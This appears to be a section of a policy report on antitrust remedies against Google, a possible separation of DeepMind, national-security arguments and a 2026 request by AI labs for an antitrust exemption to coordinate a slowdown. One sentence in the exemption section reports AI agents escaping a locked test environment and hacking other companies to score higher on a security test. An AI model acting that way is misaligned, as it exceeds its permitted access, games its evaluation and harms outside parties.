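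The settlement was at most a distant cause of Microsoft's later success in cloud computing and its backing of OpenAI, although Noahpinion connects them. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI 18 years after the settlement, and by then it had missed the shift to smartphones and changed its chief executive. Some people also credit the case with making Microsoft too cautious to crush the young Google. That is plausible, but Google was founded before the settlement, and its search engine worked in any browser.

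Picker, who considers the AT&T, IBM and Microsoft cases together, calls their precise influence "ultimately quite tricky" to work out, because nobody can see what would have happened without them. There are also few newer cases to learn from, since the Justice Department's antitrust division filed only one civil monopolisation case between 2000 and 2018, compared with nine in the 1990s.

The case for crediting enforcement is therefore strongest for the extra inventions that followed the Bell patent decree, because economists could compare the freed patents with similar ones. It is weaker for the software industry and very weak for Microsoft's later work in AI. The Microsoft case does show that a company can keep a strong research lab under a conduct order. Microsoft's researchers produced residual networks, one of the main advances in AI, four years after the order expired in 2011.

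### Sharing data and licensing technology

Google must give qualified competitors part of its search index, the catalogue of web pages it draws results from, and some data on how people use those results. It does not have to share its advertising data. Mehta ordered the sharing because the illegal contracts had brought Google queries that rivals might otherwise have received. Rare queries are especially useful, since a search engine tends to answer a question badly if it has seldom seen it before.

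The best estimate of the benefit is modest. Mehta cites a study in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues calculated that with Google's data on rare queries, Bing's users would click on 24.8% of its results or advertisements instead of 23.5%. Bing's market share would change by only about one percentage point. The estimate covers desktop computers, and Mehta expected smaller search engines to gain more than Bing.

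Access to Google's search results or index could also make a competing chatbot more accurate and help its developer win customers. A model's training does not cover later events, so developers let it look up current facts in a search engine, a method called grounding. OpenAI once asked Google for a partnership to do this, and Google declined. Access would do much less for frontier research, because looking up current facts does not make a model better at skills such as mathematics.

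European law goes further than the American order in some respects. The Digital Markets Act, a set of rules for the largest platforms, already obliges Google to share search data on fair terms. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings to specify what this duty involves, including whether chatbot providers may claim the data, and how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features that Gemini uses. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave itself power over Google's search business in October 2025, including AI Overviews but not the Gemini app. These measures can help a new lab reach users, but they don't provide chips or researchers.

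No authority has yet required a leading lab to license its AI methods. Results from the Bell and Xerox orders suggest that compulsory licensing could help newcomers, but those orders covered patents, which are already public. A leading lab's most valuable methods are secret. A court would have to decide what the lab must reveal, and would struggle to tell whether the lab had left anything out. If the order also covered future discoveries, the lab would have less reason to fund the research behind them. The Bell decree limited this problem by allowing royalties on later patents.

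Such remedies are most likely to fail because of prolonged arguments over details. Google is already complaining that the government and the states want measures beyond those Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The Google remedies last six years, which is a long time in AI, and every year of dispute uses up part of that term.

### Stricter review of deals

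After dropping its demand that Google sell its AI stakes, the government asked for advance notice of new ones. Google would have had to report any investment in, or partnership with, a company that made an AI product, even if the deal was below the ordinary reporting threshold, which was $126.4 million in 2025. Mehta refused because Google's violation had not involved an acquisition, and a court can't use one offence as a reason to police unrelated conduct.

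Only a new law could impose stricter review on the whole industry. Stricter review might preserve independent lines of research, but it could also deter investors who hope to sell, or keep a small lab from getting a partner's chips. The evidence on these effects is mixed. Companies may respond by redesigning their deals, as Nvidia apparently did with Groq. Requiring companies to report deals, without making them wait for approval, would restrict them less than a ban and would at least let the authorities see which deals they were making.

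The failed case against Meta shows why timing matters. In 2020 the FTC sued to undo Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram and 2014 purchase of WhatsApp, both of which it had allowed at the time. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly, largely because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Because the agency sued years after the purchases, it had to show that the company was dominant in a market that had since changed.

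AI changes faster than social media, so an authority that allows a purchase may have even less chance of undoing it later. Authorities also have trouble applying merger rules to the partnerships that matter most. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 and 2025 that Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. It therefore did not need to decide whether the money had helped or harmed research.

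### Public computing power

Governments can also pay for research computers, which doesn't require proving that any company broke the law. Academics are the strongest supporters of this idea, and Arrow made the economic case for it in 1962. Public funding helps people enter the field and may widen the range of ideas they try. It might also help universities keep researchers who would otherwise leave for better machines. It doesn't change the large firms' profits or their reasons for withholding a product.

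Public programmes are growing beyond the American pilot. The European Union announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip were as powerful as an Nvidia H100, all five together would have roughly a third of the computing power that DeepMind had at the end of 2025. Newer chips are more powerful, but DeepMind's supply is growing too. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 chips, or about 0.3% of DeepMind's estimated total. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing 20-fold by 2030.

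A public supercomputer like Isambard-AI can train small models and let outsiders examine larger ones. The evidence for public funding is best for this kind of research, because important ideas such as reinforcement learning began with academics on grants. If the goal is to create another leading lab, the policy is most likely to fail by dividing the machine among hundreds of projects. A government that wanted a public rival to Google would have to give most of the chips to one team and pay salaries that few public bodies could defend.

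### Would a regulator separate DeepMind from Alphabet?

No competition authority has asked a court to separate Google DeepMind from Alphabet. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for more independence, but the talks failed in 2021. If a regulator considered a separation now, it would be sensible to start with the legal questions, because much of the other work would be unnecessary if the law ruled it out.

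1. What violation would the separation cure? The rulings on search and advertising technology offer no basis for it, since neither found that DeepMind had helped Google break the law. A lawsuit in the United States could instead attack the 2014 purchase. The government has successfully challenged an acquisition decades later, when it made the chemical company DuPont give up its shares in General Motors. But it would have to show that Google's ownership of DeepMind threatens competition now. That would be difficult while OpenAI and Anthropic are at least level with Google. British law is more flexible, because the Competition and Markets Authority can order a sale after investigating a whole market, even if nobody has broken the law. Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power in 2009 to order the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick and Stansted.

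2. Does DeepMind control something that competitors need? It has excellent researchers and secret methods, but rivals have built equally good models without them. Google's chips, its cloud and its access to billions of users are harder to replace, and all of these would stay with Google. The 1984 breakup took the local telephone lines away from AT&T, but separating DeepMind would leave the equivalent assets where they are.

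3. Could a milder order do the same job? If the problem is that Google favours Gemini on phones, a court can regulate contracts and access to Android. If rival labs can't rent enough of Google's chips, it could require Google to offer them on equal terms. An order on chips would be difficult to supervise, but it would deal with the shortage directly.

4. Who would pay for the new company's research? At $2 for an hour's use of an H100, the computing power that DeepMind had at the end of 2025 would cost about $28 billion a year to rent. Given the uncertainty about how many chips it uses, the bill could be anywhere from $18 billion to $45 billion. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year in late 2026, so investors and customers will evidently support a lab of that size. But Anthropic has its own products. DeepMind would need the rights to sell Gemini, or it would depend on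 a single customer, Google.

5. What would happen to the research? An independent DeepMind would have no search revenue to protect and more reason to release products that threaten it. Google would probably build or buy another lab, which could add a competitor and perhaps a new line of research. Against this, the split would take up managers' time, and researchers might leave during the uncertainty. DeepMind would also lose its first call on Google's chips. A year of disruption could put it well behind its rivals, although users would have other models of similar quality. The greater loss would be long-term work such as AlphaFold, which Google supported for years before it had an obvious way to make money from it.

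6. How would the regulator know whether the separation had worked? It would need to decide beforehand what to measure, such as the number of labs at the frontier, the price of their models and the money going to long-term research. It could also require Google to supply chips on the old terms for a few years, but a long contract would leave the new company nearly as dependent as before.

On present evidence, an American regulator would probably stop at the first question. A British one could get further, but would have trouble with the second and third. The case would look stronger if OpenAI and Anthropic fell behind because Google refused to rent them chips, though even then, ordering Google to supply them would be the more obvious remedy.

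## National security, safety and the value of speed

The case against breaking up Google depends on the public benefiting from faster AI research, as Noah Smith assumed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for legal permission to coordinate a slower pace with his competitors. If people who run leading labs want the option of slowing down, a large firm's ability to speed up research is no longer an obvious point in its favour.

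### The national-champion argument

A national champion is a company that a government protects because it expects the company to beat foreign competitors. Supporters of this approach in AI argue that the profits of firms such as Google keep the United States ahead of China in a technology with military uses. They add that a breakup would give China an advantage, because China would not weaken its own firms in the same way. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, makes a similar argument against an AI regulator, which he warns would "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026).

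A national lead depends on the country's fastest lab, whichever company owns it. Suppose three American labs would reach an important capability in months 10, 11 and 12, and the first Chinese lab in month 16. The American lead is six months. If a breakup delays the slowest American lab by six months, the lead stays the same. The same delay to the fastest lab shortens the lead to five months, because the second lab still gets there in month 11. If the fastest lab were the only American one, the delay would eliminate the lead.

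Google finances Anthropic and rents chips to it, so a remedy that badly damaged Google could delay Anthropic as well as Google's own lab. But the divestitures that the government requested in the two Google cases would have cost Alphabet too little to do that.

Officials in the Trump administration have praised the number of American labs more than the size of any one. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, argued against intervention by saying the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also thinks competition between model developers is healthy. He worries more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction, which could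 squeeze the developers that depend on them.

China doesn't rely on a single champion either. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax compete with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and the best Chinese models trail the leaders by only months despite far less computing power. This is good evidence that a country can stay close to the frontier without concentrating its researchers in one company. It is weaker evidence that a country can lead that way, since the Chinese labs have mostly followed methods that worked elsewhere. Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in several of the smaller labs, so large firms' profits matter in China too.

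The Department of Defense made a version of the champion argument for AT&T. The department depended on the work of Bell Labs and on Western Electric, which managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory for the government. Its warnings helped AT&T keep Western Electric in 1956, but AT&T had asked for them, so they were hardly independent advice.

In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its second antitrust case against AT&T because the armed forces relied on the company's network. The department continued, and AT&T was broken up despite the military's dependence on it. American telecommunications patents increased after the breakup, but patents are weak evidence of how well a divided network would work in a war, which was Weinberger's main concern.

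### How a breakup could affect the Pentagon

In their paper on the Pentagon's access to AI, Foster and Arnold consider invention, purchasing and secrecy separately. Breaking up large technology firms could help with one and hurt another. They don't predict the overall effect, but their questions suggest several ways smaller companies might serve the military better.

Large technology firms mostly develop AI for consumers and businesses. The Pentagon can buy this AI directly or wait for defence contractors and start-ups to adapt it. A company with billions of customers has little reason to work on a problem that only an army has, while a smaller one might build its whole business on it. But if a breakup slowed the large firms' general research, military suppliers would have less to adapt.

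Smaller companies might also be more willing to sell to the Pentagon. Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. It could easily afford to lose the contract. A company that needed the money might have stayed, though it could also struggle with the slow and expensive process of becoming a military supplier. Foster and Arnold add that the appeal of foreign markets could influence a firm's choice.

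The Pentagon has moved away from relying on one supplier. It awarded JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft in 2019, then cancelled it in 2021 after a long dispute with Amazon. The replacement divided the work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon an alternative when one refuses a project or raises its price.

The risk of theft is harder to judge. A large firm can spend more on protecting its models from spies, and several smaller companies give spies more targets. But if there is only one leading lab, a thief who breaks in can take everything. Theft also matters less if developers elsewhere soon release similarly capable models for anyone to download.

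### Whether more labs mean more racing

A race can make AI more dangerous if labs cut back on testing to release first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each lab gains 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1 each instead of 3.

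They could escape by making an agreement, if each could check that the other was keeping it. Such agreements are harder to sustain as the number of labs grows. If each lab has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three labs but only 53% with six. A breakup that created another frontier lab would therefore make an agreement somewhat more fragile, while the sale of an advertising exchange would make almost no difference.

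A lab with a long lead could slow down without an agreement, but the average lead of seven weeks between recent models leaves little time for that. Concentrating the research in one company could lengthen the lead, but nobody outside could be sure that the company would use the time for safety. Competition also limits private power in a way that a company's promises cannot. Without competitors, the company could do what it liked with a very powerful technology, and its customers and the government would have no other leading lab to turn to.

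Hillebrandt's proposal to separate DeepMind from Google drew opposite predictions from people concerned about these risks. Some expected a separated lab to slow down because it would have less money and fewer chips and would no longer face pressure from Google. Others expected Google to build a replacement, so any future agreement would need one more participant. A government that broke up one company might also frighten other companies out of discussing a slowdown.

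They also disagreed about what advertising income does to a lab. A DeepMind supported by advertising could justify its budget by making small improvements to search and phones and publishing admired science. A separate DeepMind would have to find customers quickly, and might take on military or business work that Google had avoided. This argument was reasonable before ChatGPT, when Google was in no hurry to sell a chatbot, but it fits less well now that Google has merged its AI teams, put the lab under closer control and sharply increased its spending. OpenAI and Anthropic have also competed hard without an advertising monopoly to support them. DeepMind would probably race either way, and separation would mainly change how many chips it had.

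### The request for an antitrust exemption

Calls to slow down came from inside the labs in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a security test. By the end of that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system that could slow development. They wrote that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

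In his September request, Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that certain conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane had called for common standards on when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), without mentioning an exemption.

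The idea had reached Congress before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the negotiations.

Ferguson responded on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for new regulations. He said this was his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the policy (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 says the companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission for certain conversations.

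The suspicion is reasonable, because leading labs that agreed to slow down could save enormous sums on chips and keep selling their current models, and strict rules could then burden any newcomer that caught up. But a slowdown would also give followers time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect a lead. Lehane wants the strictest rules to cover only the few labs with the most capable models. That would spare small developers until they approached the frontier, where the rules could start to protect the established labs.

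Critics of the large firms are also unenthusiastic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and want a different structure for safety talks. Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, rejected a "constitution" under which AI leaders would police themselves and asked Congress to regulate instead, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

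An exemption was still a proposal in mid-November. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects the views of competition experts from across the political spectrum. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful.

### What competitors may agree to now

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. Stan notes that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, and that they don't accuse the companies of inventing the safety concerns. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal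 risk. To win, they will have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and talks about safety are not enough to show that.

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which compares the harm and any benefits to competition. An agreement to hold back better models could fail either test, because it deprives customers of improvements that rivalry would have produced. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled.

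Good intentions may not excuse an antitrust violation. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because a company cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. One of the Chamber's experts thinks the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safer AI against reduced competition. The same reasoning would make it hard for Google to defend a violation on grounds of national security or scientific progress, although judges have more freedom when they choose a remedy.

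Much cooperation on safety carries less legal risk. Miller, a lawyer, argues in the commentary *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to cooperate on safety than the dispute suggests. The table gives the likely position under American law.

| What the labs do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| One lab decides by itself to delay a model | Lawful |
| Labs jointly ask the government to impose a slowdown | Generally lawful, because the law protects joint lobbying |
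| Labs share research on safety tests or security flaws | Usually lawful if they keep prices and product plans out of it |
| Labs write a common safety standard through an open process | Judged by its effects, and riskier if it excludes competitors |
| Labs agree when to release models or how fast to improve them | High risk without an exemption |

Companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear an investigation. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggests protecting specified kinds of safety work, perhaps with an exemption modelled on the existing one for sharing information about cyber threats. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed plan. Several of the Chamber's experts favour this route because the authorities can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal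 a law. However, a letter would not stop customers from suing.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by setting the limits itself, because a lab that obeys a law is not making an agreement with its rivals. Elected officials would decide how much speed to give up, and the limits would apply even to an American newcomer that had never joined the labs' talks. They would not cover Chinese labs without an international agreement.
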